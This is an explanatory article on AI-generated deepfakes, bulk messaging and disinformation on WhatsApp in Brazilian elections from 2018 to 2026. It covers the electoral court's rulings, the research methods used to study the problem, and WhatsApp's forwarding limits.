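# Deepfakes, AI-generated disinformation and WhatsApp in Brazilian elections, 2018 to 2026

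## How Brazilian elections, the electoral court and WhatsApp work

False stories, forged documents and misleading videos have circulated on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, in every Brazilian election since 2018. Since 2022, some of this material has been made with artificial intelligence (AI), including faked newscasts and cloned voices of politicians. Much of the official response has come from a specialised electoral court, which banned deepfakes from campaigns in 2024. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

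### The calendar, the vote and the court

Brazilians vote every two years, normally in October, alternating between general and municipal elections. In 2018, 2022 and 2026 they chose a president, state governors, and members of Congress and the state assemblies. In 2020 and 2024 they chose mayors and city councillors. Voting is compulsory for literate citizens between 18 and 70.

To win in the first round, a candidate for president or governor needs more than half of the valid votes, which exclude blank and spoiled ones. The same rule applies to candidates for mayor in cities with more than 200,000 voters. If nobody wins a majority, the top two meet in a runoff a few weeks later. The two rounds were on 2 and 30 October in 2022 and on 4 and 25 October in 2026. Fact-checkers and judges therefore have very little time to respond to a fake that appears in the last days before a runoff.

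Voters type a candidate's number into an electronic machine, see the name and photograph, and press a key to confirm. The machines have no internet connection. When the polls close, each one prints its totals, which anyone can compare with the figures the electoral court publishes online. There is no paper record of each individual vote. Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, campaigned for one, but the lower house of Congress voted his proposal down in August 2021. He had already spoken of election fraud in September 2018, in a live broadcast from hospital after he was stabbed, according to a Mozilla Foundation case study of the 2022 elections.

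The electoral court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE) does three jobs that many countries give to separate bodies:

- It runs national elections, including the machines and the count.
- It writes binding rules, known as resolutions, on how election law applies. It has to finish them by 5 March of the election year.
- It judges disputes, from a complaint about a single post to a case that can cost a winner their office.

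Three of the electoral court's seven judges also sit on the Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, or STF), which can overrule the electoral court on constitutional questions. The electoral court sits above 27 regional courts and many local electoral judges, who are the first to hear most cases in municipal elections.

The electoral court can respond quickly because the judges who see a new problem in one election can write a rule about it for the next. But they also apply rules they wrote themselves. When the rumour is that the court rigged the count, the court rules on an accusation against itself, which is awkward even if the ruling is sound.

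The court's rules apply to technology companies as well as candidates. Meta (2024) published an account of its measures for that year's municipal elections on WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram under two of the court's resolutions. In October 2026, the court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, rejected a proposal to restrict WhatsApp political channels with more than 200,000 followers before the runoff, and wanted it left for the 2028 elections (Fontes, 2026).

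Most campaign restrictions apply only to electoral propaganda, a neutral term in Brazilian law for any material that asks for votes or discourages them. The official campaign begins on 16 August, and a candidate who explicitly asks for votes earlier risks a fine. The court's main resolution on propaganda exempts messages that individuals send by consent in private or in restricted groups, which leaves much ordinary WhatsApp traffic outside the propaganda rules.

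The usual remedy against unlawful material online is a takedown order. When a candidate, party or prosecutor complains, an electoral judge can order a platform to remove a particular item, often within hours and before hearing the other side. The order has to identify the item, normally by its web address. This works for an Instagram post, but a private WhatsApp message has no web address, and thousands of phones may have copies by the time a judge hears of it.

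### The main candidates

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a former union leader, belongs to the left-wing Workers' Party (PT) and was president from 2003 to 2010. In 2018 he was in prison on a corruption conviction that the Supreme Court later annulled, and the PT ran Fernando Haddad instead. Haddad lost to Jair Bolsonaro, a right-wing former army captain. In 2022 Lula beat Bolsonaro, who had since joined the Liberal Party (PL).

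The electoral court barred Bolsonaro from office in 2023, and in 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup. His son Flávio, a senator, ran in his place in 2026. Flávio came first in the first round on 4 October but lost the runoff to Lula three weeks later.

### WhatsApp as a channel

*Painel TIC Integridade da Informação* (2026), by the Brazilian internet statistics centre Cetic.br, surveyed 5,250 internet users aged 16 or over in August and September 2025. Of these, 91% reported using WhatsApp every day and 54% practically all the time. Instagram and YouTube came next, each with 73% daily use. Messaging apps were also the most common daily source of information about current events, at 60%, ahead of short-video feeds and television news. The survey was conducted online, so it did not cover Brazilians who are offline.

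Part of the reason is price, since many mobile plans do not count WhatsApp traffic against the customer's data allowance, a practice known as zero-rating. *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (Hale, Belisario and colleagues, 2024) notes that each operator chooses which apps to offer free and that WhatsApp is always among them. It adds that most Brazilians go online only by phone and under a data cap. In 2018, BBC News' *How WhatsApp is being abused in Brazil's elections* reported that people who could not afford an internet plan could still use WhatsApp, and that it had taken on some of the functions social networks have in other countries.

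There is little evidence that people believe rumours because checking them uses up data. Among Cetic.br's respondents who do not always check information, 36% said they forget and 33% that they lack the time, while only 8% mentioned having no internet access or not wanting to use up their plan. The true share for access and data is probably higher, because an online survey will miss some of the people with the worst connections, but it would have to be a lot higher to be the main explanation.

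WhatsApp contains several kinds of space, and false content behaves differently in each:

- Private chats connect two people.
- Groups hold up to 1,024 members, all of whom can usually post. Families, churches, workplaces and neighbourhoods have them. A member normally gets in through an administrator.
- Public groups are groups whose invitation link somebody has posted on the web, so that any stranger can join.
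- Channels, which WhatsApp introduced in 2023, are one-way. Administrators post, followers read and react, and there is no limit on the number of followers.

Channels are the newest of these and have grown very large. Congressman André Janones created a channel called "Lula's Army" in April 2026. After Lula did poorly in the first round, Janones used it to tell supporters what to post and where. BBC News Mundo's *El “ejército digital” de 10 millones de personas en WhatsApp* (2026) puts its size at 10 million people. Freitas (2026) reports in *Brazil’s left reinvented the right’s online playbook. It helped Lula win* that analysts partly credit the channel with his victory. They may be right, but a follower count cannot show how many votes the channel changed. The right had been better at campaigning on WhatsApp for years. In 2018, private groups spread videos, messages and disinformation for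 Jair Bolsonaro's campaign.

Content moves between these spaces mainly by forwarding, which takes a couple of taps. According to the TSE's guide to WhatsApp for the 2026 elections, users can forward a message to only five chats at a time, and forwarded messages carry a label indicating that the sender may not have written them. The label does not identify the original author, so a video posted as an obvious joke on TikTok can reach a family group from an aunt without the name of the account that posted it.

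A lot of what circulates on WhatsApp starts elsewhere. The fact-checking agency Lupa describes the app as faster and harder to trace than other platforms, and as a place where rumours from other networks go viral, according to a summary of its report in *Como o WhatsApp se tornou a linha central de transmissão* (Caniato, 2026).

Messages are hard to trace because WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the recipients' phones can unscramble it. WhatsApp's servers relay the message but cannot decrypt it, so neither the company nor a court can search its content in transit. This encryption covers private chats and groups, including public groups, though anyone who joins a group can read what members post from then on. It does not cover channels. WhatsApp still has some information about messages, such as which accounts exist and how fast they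 send, and can use it to ban accounts.

### What researchers can see

Hale and colleagues state that WhatsApp's encryption leaves no way to capture a representative sample of messages. Such a sample would require access to all messages, or at least a way to give each one a known chance of selection. Researchers therefore work with partial data, and nobody can say what share of the election messages Brazilians received were false, what share of the false ones involved AI, or how many people saw a particular fake.

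The oldest method is to study public groups. A team collects invitation links from the web, joins hundreds of groups and records everything in them. This yields a lot of dated material, so researchers can follow an image from group to group. But people who join political groups full of strangers are unusually keen on politics. Correio Braziliense's *Menos política em app de mensagem* (2025) covers a survey of 3,113 people by InternetLab and Rede Conhecimento Social. Most respondents preferred to keep quiet about politics to preserve peace in the family, while the heated arguments went on in more specialised groups. If so, public groups over-represent heated arguments, and a study based on them will probably overstate how much political material an average user sees.

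Tiplines are WhatsApp numbers where users can send suspicious messages and receive fact-checks. They can collect messages from private chats because users choose what to forward. Three Brazilian fact-checking organisations shared their tipline data with Hale and colleagues, covering 49,422 submissions from 14,959 users between 1 September and 15 November 2022. Those users had to know that the number existed and doubt the message, so a fake that everyone believes may never be submitted. However, Hale and colleagues cite a comparison from India's 2019 election in which tiplines received a significant share of the popular content in public groups, often before it had spread in the large ones. This is decent evidence that tiplines pick up what is circulating, at least in India, but the number of submissions does not measure how many people saw a message.

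The third option is donated data. Volunteers share messages from their own chats, or a group's administrator lets researchers in, and the researchers remove names and phone numbers. This is the best way to study family and church groups, but volunteers are rarely typical, and the other people in a chat may not have consented.

### How deepfakes are made

The techniques below all rely on neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large numbers of examples. This account mostly follows *Deepfakes* (Alkmin, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a technical guide from Brazil's data protection agency.

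Face swapping puts one person's face on another person's body and leaves the clothes, movements and background unchanged. In one common method, a network called an encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a second network, a decoder, rebuilds the face from those numbers. The method trains one shared encoder with two decoders, the first on pictures of person A and the second on pictures of person B. The numbers come to represent things both faces have, such as the angle of the head or an open mouth. To make the swap, the software encodes each frame of A and rebuilds it with B's decoder, which produces B's face with A's expression.

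A related technique, facial reenactment, keeps the person's identity but changes their facial movements. The comedian Jordan Peele used it in 2018 to make Barack Obama appear to insult a political opponent, as a warning about the technology. Before these tools, a forger could paste a head onto a photograph by hand, but faking a moving face convincingly took skilled people and a lot of time. It was easier to cut up a real interview, but the forger could then use only words already on the recording.

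Voice-cloning software uses recordings of a person to learn what distinguishes their voice, including its rhythm and intonation. It can then read out typed text in that voice, or change the voice in a recording of someone else while keeping the words. Very short samples give poorer copies, and past a certain point extra recordings add little. Politicians have hours of speeches online, so finding enough audio is easy. Older ways to fake a voice include using a human impersonator and splicing recordings. Cloned audio suits WhatsApp well because a voice message has no picture to inspect and people don't expect studio quality.

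Text-to-video systems generate video of a scene from a user's written description, without needing a recording of the event. Many of them are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to real images or video until nothing recognisable is left, and the network learns to remove the noise a little at a time. To generate a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the description.

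The conventional counterpart to a generated video is old footage with a false caption, such as a crowd from another year presented as yesterday's rally. Fact-checkers can usually show that the caption is false by finding the original footage. A generated video may have no original, so they have to rely on visual flaws, detection software or evidence of what really happened that day.

Conventional manipulation means forgery, selective cutting or false captioning without AI. In its guide, the data protection agency calls much of it "cheapfakes" and warns against treating it as the lesser problem. Alkmin and colleagues cite research finding that simple visual disinformation had lasting effects, often larger than those of deepfakes. Cheapfakes take minutes to make, and some have the advantage of using real footage with only a misleading caption added.

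Synthetic content is a broader category than deepfakes, covering any text, image, audio or video made or altered with AI, whether or not it deceives anyone. For example, a campaign jingle with a computer-generated singer is synthetic content but not a deepfake. In *Inteligência artificial e eleições*, a study for the free-expression organisation Article 19, Brito (2025) argues that AI tools can help candidates with little money compete, as well as help people deceive voters.

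Researchers disagree about what counts as a deepfake. Alkmin and colleagues describe a review of 826 scientific papers, all of which tied the word to AI. The papers' definitions differed on whether the maker must intend to deceive, how much of the material must be changed, and whether the person shown must exist. The electoral court adopted its own, narrower legal definition in September 2026.

That looseness is one reason to be careful with a figure from Cetic.br's survey, in which 41% of internet users reported coming across deepfakes every day. The figure reflects what people think they saw. When the same survey asked respondents to tell true stories from false ones, those who were confident they could spot falsehoods did no better than the rest.

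## Bulk messaging on WhatsApp in the 2018 presidential election

On 18 October 2018, ten days before the runoff between Jair Bolsonaro and Fernando Haddad, Patrícia Campos Mello reported in the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo that companies were paying for bulk WhatsApp messages against Haddad's Workers' Party (PT). She wrote that they were also planning a large operation for the week before the vote. Bulk messaging (*disparo em massa*) means automatically sending the same message to many phone numbers.

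### How the service worked

According to a summary by Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian political news site, Campos Mello put the contracts at up to R$12 million each, for hundreds of millions of messages. The buyers she named included Havan, a department store chain whose owner, Luciano Hang, was openly campaigning for Bolsonaro. Brazilian law bars companies from donating to campaigns, so any company that paid for such messages was making an illegal, undeclared donation.

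An agency starts with a list of phone numbers. A campaign is allowed to use its own list of supporters who gave their numbers voluntarily, but not to buy one. Campos Mello reported that agencies sold lists sorted by region and sometimes by income, and that many of the numbers came illegally from debt collectors or phone company employees. A document from Brazil's Congress reproduces the prices she reported: R$0.08 to R$0.12 per message to a campaign's own list, and R$0.30 to R$0.40 if the agency supplied the numbers. The document also names four agencies: Quickmobile, Yacows, Croc Services and SMS Market.

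The agency then needs many WhatsApp accounts, since WhatsApp bans accounts that send too many messages too fast. The best description comes from the lawsuits that followed. In his lead opinion, published by the TSE (2021), Judge Luis Felipe Salomão quoted the website of a service linked to Yacows. It advertised three shifts a day from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., a capacity of 40,000 to 75,000 messages a day, and reports of which messages recipients had read. The service used only Brazilian SIM cards, saying that foreign numbers were rejected more often and looked more like spam. In December 2018 Folha ran a second story, about fraud with taxpayer numbers. The PT's coalition then alleged that the scheme had used the details of 10,000 people born between 1932 and 1953 to register SIM cards and open WhatsApp accounts.

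WhatsApp groups were a separate channel. Bolsonaro's campaign accounts listed one digital firm, AM4, which had received R$115,000. Former employees and clients told Folha that AM4 generated foreign phone numbers through sites such as TextNow and used them to run or join groups. The foreign area codes reportedly let these administrators avoid WhatsApp's spam filters and its limits at the time of 256 members per group and 20 chats per forward. Much of the content came from supporters rather than the campaign.

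The figures in the story are hard to reconcile. At the quoted prices, R$12 million would buy 30 million to 150 million messages, and an agency sending 75,000 a day would need more than a year to send even 30 million. But the same website also claimed it could send millions of messages, and buyers could have hired several agencies at once, so the discrepancy doesn't refute the story. The "hundreds of millions" figure comes from Folha's reporting on the contracts and is not a count of messages voters received. The court never established how many were sent.

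### The answers of those accused

Hang told Folha that he had no idea what bulk messaging was and added, "We don't have that need", according to Brazil Reports' *Pro-Bolsonaro bankers finance anti-Haddad electoral propaganda distributed via Whatsapp*. Quickmobile and Yacows also denied the allegations. AM4 said it did not send messages automatically and that volunteers had created the groups. It admitted only to running broadcast lists, groups for reporting fake news, and state groups it called content committees.

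Bolsonaro responded the next day in a short video interview (Congresso em Foco, *Bolsonaro nega participação em fraude no WhatsApp e anuncia ação contra Haddad*, 2018). He disparaged Folha as a source and pointed out that the story never accused him of hiring or directing companies or bots. He also announced legal action against Haddad for calling him a criminal. He said any support from businessmen was voluntary (Arab News, *Brazil front-runner accused of illegal campaign practices*, 2018). His lawyer, Tiago Ayres, said there was no evidence connecting the campaign with the companies (DW, *Online dirty tricks in Brazil presidential race?*).

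Bolsonaro's point about the story was fair, since Campos Mello had described companies buying messages that helped him, not that he had ordered them. The distinction matters less under Brazilian law, because a winner can lose office over an abuse that benefited them even if they took no part in it.

Bolsonaro's coalition also asked the electoral court to take the story offline and grant a right of reply. It argued that the reporter was a left-winger and that nobody had contacted the candidate for comment. On 20 October, Judge Sérgio Banhos refused to suspend the story (TSE, 2018). The court can act against a statement as knowingly false only if the falsehood is obvious without investigation, and he found no such statement in the article. He noted that the prosecutor general had already ordered a federal police inquiry into whether the Bolsonaro or Haddad campaign had used a professional scheme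 to spread false news.

Meanwhile, somebody hacked Campos Mello's WhatsApp account and sent pro-Bolsonaro messages to her contacts. A man also threatened her in two phone calls, according to Global Voices' *Brazilian journalists face hacking doxxing and other threats as election draws near* (2018). Between 19 and 23 October, one of Folha's WhatsApp numbers received more than 220,000 messages from about 50,000 accounts.

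### Other campaigns

Bulk messaging also came up in campaigns other than Bolsonaro's. Croc Services offered the presidential campaign of Geraldo Alckmin, of the centre-right PSDB, a bulk-messaging package that included the firm's own phone list for R$8.7 million. The campaign turned it down, according to Congresso em Foco. A partner in the firm said he hadn't known the practice was illegal. In the race for governor of the Federal District, someone used Yacows' platform to send at least four bulk messages attacking the incumbent, Rodrigo Rollemberg, under the name of his opponent Ibaneis Rocha. Rocha's team denied hiring the service, according to Congresso em Foco's *Governador eleito do Distrito Federal foi beneficiado por disparos em massa* (2018).

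Brito Cruz, Massaro and Borges (2019), in *‘Leaflets’, memes, and chain messages*, tried to find out who else was sending bulk messages. They worked at the research centre InternetLab and posted a form on Facebook and Twitter asking voters to send in political messages they had received from unknown numbers. They received 78 responses, 11 of which concerned SMS. The messages were linked to a wide range of parties, including the PT and the PSL, Bolsonaro's party at the time, and some promoted candidates for Congress and state assemblies. Some looked like ordinary campaign leaflets.

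The sample is tiny and self-selected, and the form couldn't show whether a campaign, an agency or a supporter had sent a given message. The responses show that unsolicited political messages came from more than one camp, but not that all camps sent them on the same scale. Brito Cruz and colleagues also cite a survey by the firm Opinion Box in which 26% of Brazilians over 16 had received messages about politics from unknown numbers during the campaign.

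### What researchers measured in public groups

Most of the figures on false content in 2018 come from public WhatsApp groups. For *(Mis)Information Dissemination in WhatsApp* (2019), Resende, Melo and colleagues searched Google, Twitter and Facebook for WhatsApp invitation links together with the names of politicians and parties. They found 3,444 links, of which 1,828 still worked, and joined as many groups as their phones had memory for. Overlapping teams at the Federal University of Minas Gerais used the same approach in two later papers, *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) and *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp* (Reis, Melo and colleagues, 2020).

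| Study | Public groups | Period in 2018 | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resende and colleagues | 364 | 16 August to 7 October | 789,914 messages, including 110,954 images |
| Melo and colleagues | 414 | 15 August to 1 November | about 416,000 images, 258,000 of them distinct |
| Reis and colleagues | over 400 | August to November | over 34,000 images, with 135 distinct ones confirmed false |

All three studies focus on images, because people edit text as they pass it on but usually forward a picture unchanged. Their software computes a short fingerprint from how each picture looks, so it can recognise a resized or slightly altered copy. The researchers then compare these fingerprints with those of pictures that fact-checkers have already examined, or run the image through Google's reverse image search to see whether a fact-checking site comes up.

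The share of images found false depends heavily on which ones are counted, and it was very high among the most popular. Brito Cruz and colleagues cite an October 2018 report by the fact-checking agency Lupa, which found that only 4 of the 50 most-shared images in 347 groups were true. Reis and colleagues cite the same check as finding 88% of the images fake or misleading. Melo and colleagues similarly report that 10% of the top 61 images were true.

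The 88% figure may overstate the share of falsehoods, because an image that isn't true may be a joke or an opinion, and Resende and colleagues found that images in these groups usually carried satire, news or activism. More importantly, all of these figures describe only the few dozen most-shared images. Among all the images posted, confirmed falsehoods were a small minority. The 135 false images in Reis and colleagues were posted 2,209 times, by 919 users in 184 groups. Those posts account for about 6% of the images in their dataset, or about 0.5% of the much larger total in Melo and colleagues (neither paper explains the difference). Both percentages are minimums, since fact-checkers examine only a fraction of what circulates.

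Resende and colleagues also found that a few groups did most of the spreading, and that 30% of the false images they identified appeared on WhatsApp before elsewhere on the web. In separate work on text messages, summarised by Melo and colleagues, Resende's team found that misinformation reached more groups and users than other messages. Part of that difference may arise because fact-checkers tend to pick rumours that are already popular.

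Melo and colleagues report Bursztyn and Birnbaum's finding that right-wing groups were more active than left-wing ones in spreading political content. According to *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020), a study of Venezuelan refugees' WhatsApp groups, Bursztyn and Birnbaum joined political groups before the vote, linked users who shared a group, and tracked which media sources each side passed on. A side with more motivated supporters would show the same pattern, so the finding does not establish that right-wing groups were more dishonest. Hale and colleagues note that Machado and colleagues (2019) also documented misinformation networks in publicly linked groups.

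Nobody knows how many public groups existed, and these samples miss family chats. Resende and colleagues cite research attributing 51% of the spread of fake news on WhatsApp during the election to family groups. More importantly for this case, researchers in public groups can't see the messages an agency sends to people's private chats from a phone list. The public-group studies are therefore good evidence about partisan rumours, but they provide very little evidence about the bulk messaging that Folha described.

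### Typical false items

A tipline gives a view from outside the public groups. Comprova, a project in which 24 newsrooms worked together on fact-checks, received 105,078 WhatsApp messages over 12 weeks. In his analysis, Burgos, in *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil*, describes the typical item as a real photograph of voting machines with a false caption about fraud against Bolsonaro. Other examples include:

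- A fake screenshot of a chat in which Haddad and a former head of the state oil company Petrobras coordinated attacks on Bolsonaro with Folha. Users sent it in 663 times.
- A real police photograph of an arrested gang, with a baseless claim that their stolen money would fund Haddad's campaign.
- Official pictures of PT members meeting election observers, with text claiming that the meeting was secret and meant to rig the vote.
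- A chain message accusing the electoral authority of inflating the number of absent and spoiled votes, which arrived 541 times with identical wording.

Pro-Bolsonaro items dominated, but false material against him circulated too. Four of the most popular audio recordings, including the second most shared, were versions of a theory that he had staged his own stabbing. Burgos found nothing about gender, abortion or gun laws among the 200 most-shared images, even though the press had covered such rumours heavily. These rumours may have circulated less than reported, or the people who contacted Comprova may have thought them too silly to check.

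*The New Republic*'s article *Are Brazil's Businesses Cheating to Help an Extremist Win the Presidency?* mentions a crudely edited photo of a book by Haddad, with added pages in which he seemed to defend incest. Poynter reported that on the eve of the runoff, 41 users posted to 33 groups an invented poll that gave Bolsonaro 77% of valid votes.

All of this was conventional manipulation, and none of it required AI.

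### The lawsuits and the rulings of October 2021

The PT's coalition filed its first case on the day of the Folha story and a second in December 2018. It asked the electoral court to remove Bolsonaro and his vice-president, Hamilton Mourão, and to bar Bolsonaro from office for eight years. It alleged abuse of economic power, meaning the use of money on a scale that distorts an election, and misuse of the media. The court ruled on both cases on 28 October 2021, almost three years into the four-year presidential term, although the law sets a one-year limit for such cases.

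Salomão concluded that an organised network of supporters and people close to Bolsonaro had used bulk messaging to benefit the winning ticket. His most direct evidence came from WhatsApp, which had sent notices to the four agencies in October 2018 for offering services that broke its terms. It had also banned an account associated with Yacows on 11 October, a week before Folha's story, and two associated with SMS Market on 25 October, after detecting signs of automated sending.

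He then added evidence from two Supreme Court inquiries into online attacks on public institutions. Congresswoman Joice Hasselmann, a former ally of Bolsonaro, testified about paid bots that sent messages through providers abroad. Federal police reports described pages run by people around Bolsonaro, mostly on Facebook and Instagram. The bans show that two agencies were probably sending bulk messages during the campaign, but not what they sent or who paid. The link to Bolsonaro's WhatsApp campaign rests largely on his circle's behavior on other platforms. Judges Sérgio Banhos and Carlos Horbach thought even the scheme's existence was unproven, as O Popular's *TSE forma maioria contra cassação de Bolsonaro* reports.

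Even so, the court dismissed both cases unanimously. To remove a winner, it doesn't have to find that an abuse could have changed the result, but it does have to find that the abuse was sufficiently grave. Salomão named five things to look at:

- what the messages said, and whether they were negative propaganda or actually false;
- how voters reacted to the content;
- how many messages went out;
- how far the candidates took part;
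- whether companies paid for it.

Salomão found the evidence insufficient on all of them, though there were signs that Bolsonaro knew. WhatsApp had told the court in November 2019 that it kept user records for six months at most, and that these would not have shown the content or reach of the messages anyway. Salomão also faulted the PT's coalition for relying mostly on newspaper articles.

The court ruled that, in future elections, using messaging apps to send disinformation in bulk in a way that harms opponents and benefits a candidate can count as abuse of economic power, misuse of the media, or both. Only Horbach voted against this standard, objecting that it stretched the idea of "media" too far, according to the TSE bulletin on the session. Judge Alexandre de Moraes, who was due to lead the court in 2022, warned that anyone responsible for bulk disinformation in the next election would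 lose office and go to jail, as O Popular's *Cassação de Bolsonaro e Mourão é rejeitada sob recados do TSE* reports. In December the court wrote the standard into its rules for 2022, according to O Popular's *TSE reforça que disparo em massa pode levar à cassação de mandato*.

Three of the standard's five factors concern the messages' content, how voters reacted and how far the messages spread, and WhatsApp's encryption hides much of this. A well-run operation could therefore break the rule without leaving enough evidence to prove it.

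The same day, the court removed Fernando Francischini, a state deputy from Paraná, in a case that did not raise these problems. On election day in 2018, while still a federal congressman, he had claimed in a live social media broadcast that the voting machines were rigged. The regional court had cleared him, and prosecutors appealed. A majority of the electoral court cancelled his election and barred him from office for eight years, counted from 2018. Salomão rejected parliamentary immunity as a defence and held that social networks count as media under the law. Horbach dissented again, partly because he saw no clear proof that the broadcast had affected the election.

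The judges could watch Francischini's broadcast, identify the speaker and check the claim. This largely explains why a deputy lost his seat over a single video, while nobody lost office over the much larger alleged bulk-messaging operation.

### Did WhatsApp decide the election?

Haddad argued at the time that businessmen had used illegal funding to tamper with the first round and meant to do it again in the runoff. *LAB*, in *Bolsonaro's dirty tricks*, also suggested that the messages could have determined the first-round result, and pointed to a late surge in the polls for Bolsonaro and his allies. Other evidence supports this reading. Brito Cruz, in a later book quoted by Salomão, described Bolsonaro's supporters as running the most numerous open groups, with the most sophisticated automation. He also cited Datafolha polling in which Bolsonaro's voters were the most likely to have a WhatsApp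 account.

These facts are consistent with the claim, but also with WhatsApp having changed few votes. A late surge can come from voters abandoning weaker candidates, and a popular candidate will have more supporters creating groups. The large operation that Folha said was planned for late October cannot explain the first-round result on 7 October, although earlier bulk messages might. Bolsonaro won the runoff by about 55% to 45%, so WhatsApp would have had to switch roughly one valid vote in twenty to change the outcome. That is a large effect for messages that many recipients already agreed with.

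The dismissal of the lawsuits doesn't show that the effect was small, because neither the judges nor researchers had the evidence to measure it. WhatsApp was clearly important to how Bolsonaro campaigned, but no one has proven that it won him the presidency. Testing that claim would have required comparing similar voters with more and less exposure to WhatsApp, as researchers did in a 2022 experiment.

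## WhatsApp's limits on forwarding and bulk messaging

WhatsApp cannot find and delete false messages because messages are encrypted, so it has made forwarding slower for everyone and banned accounts that send messages in bulk. After 2018, the electoral court outlawed bulk messaging in campaigns, and it now passes complaints to WhatsApp.

### The forwarding caps

Until mid-2018, users could forward a message to about 250 chats at once. WhatsApp began lowering that limit after rumours on the app preceded mob killings in India.

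| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | "Forwarded" label, and a cap of 20 chats at a time (5 in India) |
| January 2019 | Cap of 5 chats at a time worldwide |
| August 2019 | "Forwarded many times" label |
| April 2020 | Messages with that label can go to only 1 chat at a time |
| 2022 | A message that someone has already forwarded can go to only 1 group at a time |

The TSE's WhatsApp guide for 2026 lists the limits introduced since 2019 as still in force.

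The labels work with encryption because each forwarded message carries a counter inside the encrypted part. Every phone that forwards the message adds one to the counter, and the "forwarded many times" label appears when it reaches five. The counter measures how many times a message has been passed along in a chain, not how many people received it. If someone uploads the same video to 50 groups, every copy arrives without a label because none of them was forwarded.

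The caps also apply per action, so a user who has sent a message to five chats can select it again and send it to five more, or save a video and upload it as new. These extra steps are a small obstacle for a committed activist, but they probably deter someone who forwards messages out of habit.

WhatsApp announced in April 2020 that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70% after it limited forwarding them to one chat at a time. The figure is global and covers both true and false messages, and some of the drop could come from people re-uploading files instead of forwarding them.

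### Why group size matters

The same forwarding cap can work in private chats and fail in groups. Suppose, for example, that 10% of the people who receive a message forward it, always to as many chats as the cap allows.

- **In private chats with a cap of 20**, each recipient produces 0.10 × 20 = 2 new chats on average. The audience doubles at every step.
- **In private chats with a cap of 5**, each recipient produces 0.10 × 5 = 0.5. The audience halves at every step and the chain dies.

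If a message travels through groups of 100 people and only 1% of members forward it, one person per group does so. With a cap of five, each group passes the message to five more, and the fifth step reaches 3,125 new groups. With a cap of one, each group passes it to only one more, so the number of new groups at each step stays the same on average.

Larger groups undo some of that. If 1% of a full group of 1,024 members forward a message, about ten people would send it to ten more groups, even with a cap of 1. The share who forward is probably lower in very large groups, and many of the new groups would have members in common, so this is close to a worst case.

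### The simulation by Melo and colleagues

Melo and colleagues tested the caps on networks built from real public groups. Alongside their Brazilian data from 2018, they collected messages from 5,839 political groups in India and 217 in Indonesia around those countries' 2019 elections. They treated two groups as connected if at least one person belonged to both. In Brazil, 65% of the groups formed a single connected cluster, with an average distance of about three steps between groups.

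The model comes from epidemiology. A *susceptible* user has not received the message, an *exposed* user has received it but not shared it, and an *infected* user has shared it. Each run works as follows:

1. One random user starts out infected.
2. Infected users send the message to their groups, up to the forwarding cap.
3. Everyone in those groups becomes exposed.
4. Each exposed user has a fixed chance of becoming infected and sharing it in turn.
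5. The process repeats until the message stops spreading or everyone is infected.

The researchers compared forwarding caps of 5, 20 and 256, the last being WhatsApp's limit for broadcast lists. They also varied how shareable the message was, from 0.1% to 100%.

According to the paper's conclusion, lower caps slowed the spread by about a factor of ten, or by up to a factor of a hundred compared with the limit of 256. But they did not stop highly viral content. The number of exposed users rose quickly under every cap, and a message could reach the whole network within 60 rounds.

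That result comes partly from the basic model's assumption that exposed users never lose interest. They get another chance to share in every round, so even a dull message eventually reaches everyone. Melo and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which messages expire. With a cap of 5 and a sharing probability of 10%, a message that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 reached nearly all of them.

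A 10% chance per round is high for most images, though. In the real data, nearly 80% of images appeared only once, and a similar share lasted no more than two days. The finding therefore applies best to the rare item that many people want to pass on. The model also leaves out private chats, which could speed up the spread, and it predates both the one-chat cap and the larger groups.

A delay can still be valuable in an election. In a version that used waiting times from real images, a message reached about half of the Brazilian users in roughly two days. If a cap extends that to a week, a fake posted on the Friday before a Sunday runoff won't reach most of its audience before the vote, and fact-checkers will have more time to respond to one posted earlier.

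### The postponement of Communities

In April 2022, WhatsApp announced Communities, a feature that links several groups and lets administrators send announcements to thousands of people at once. It said Brazil would not get the feature until after that October's election. Bolsonaro, then president and running for re-election, called the arrangement unacceptable and objected to Brazil being treated differently from other countries. WhatsApp said it had made the decision itself, not on the electoral court's orders.

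Federal prosecutors wanted WhatsApp to delay its Communities feature longer, into 2023, because they feared unrest after the 2022 election. Communities launched in much of the world in November 2022 and in Brazil in January 2023.

The delay made sense because group size matters so much to how messages spread. Its effect on the election is unknown, but it can't have kept large political audiences off messaging apps altogether, since Telegram already allowed groups of up to 200,000 people.

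### The ban on bulk messaging

The forwarding caps would not have stopped the operation that Folha described in 2018, because an agency that sends a message directly to thousands of numbers is not forwarding it. The electoral court's main propaganda resolution, from December 2019, prohibits sending electoral propaganda in bulk by instant message without the recipients' consent. In 2021 the court extended the ban to hired tools and services that the app does not provide and that break its terms of use.

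According to *Propaganda eleitoral na Internet* (2024), an explainer on the rules, candidates and parties can still send their own content through messaging apps as long as they do not contract for bulk sending. Private individuals may not pay for bulk sending either.

WhatsApp's own policy is stricter in some respects. According to the TSE's guide, candidates and campaigns may not use the WhatsApp Business Platform, the company's tool for automated messaging. A campaign can also lose its account for messaging people without their consent, even if a volunteer types every message. In January 2026, a technology group within Lula's party, the PT (2026), proposed that the court ban political messages sent through any WhatsApp Business account or automated sending service during an election year. This would have given much of the company's policy the force of electoral law.

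WhatsApp enforces its policy mainly through bans. Meta (2022) reported banning about 8 million accounts a month worldwide. It also sued companies that sold bulk messaging, and said that Brazilian judges had ruled for WhatsApp in every case. For the 2024 municipal elections, Meta (2024) reported about 4.8 million bans in Brazil for bulk messaging or spam between 1 August and 31 October. The total includes ordinary commercial spam, and Meta did not say how many of the accounts had sent anything political.

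The bans have also affected the left. Before the 2022 campaign, WhatsApp suspended accounts connected with Lulaverso, a project that distributed pro-Lula stickers and memes, as Congresso em Foco reported. The PT said it did not run the accounts.

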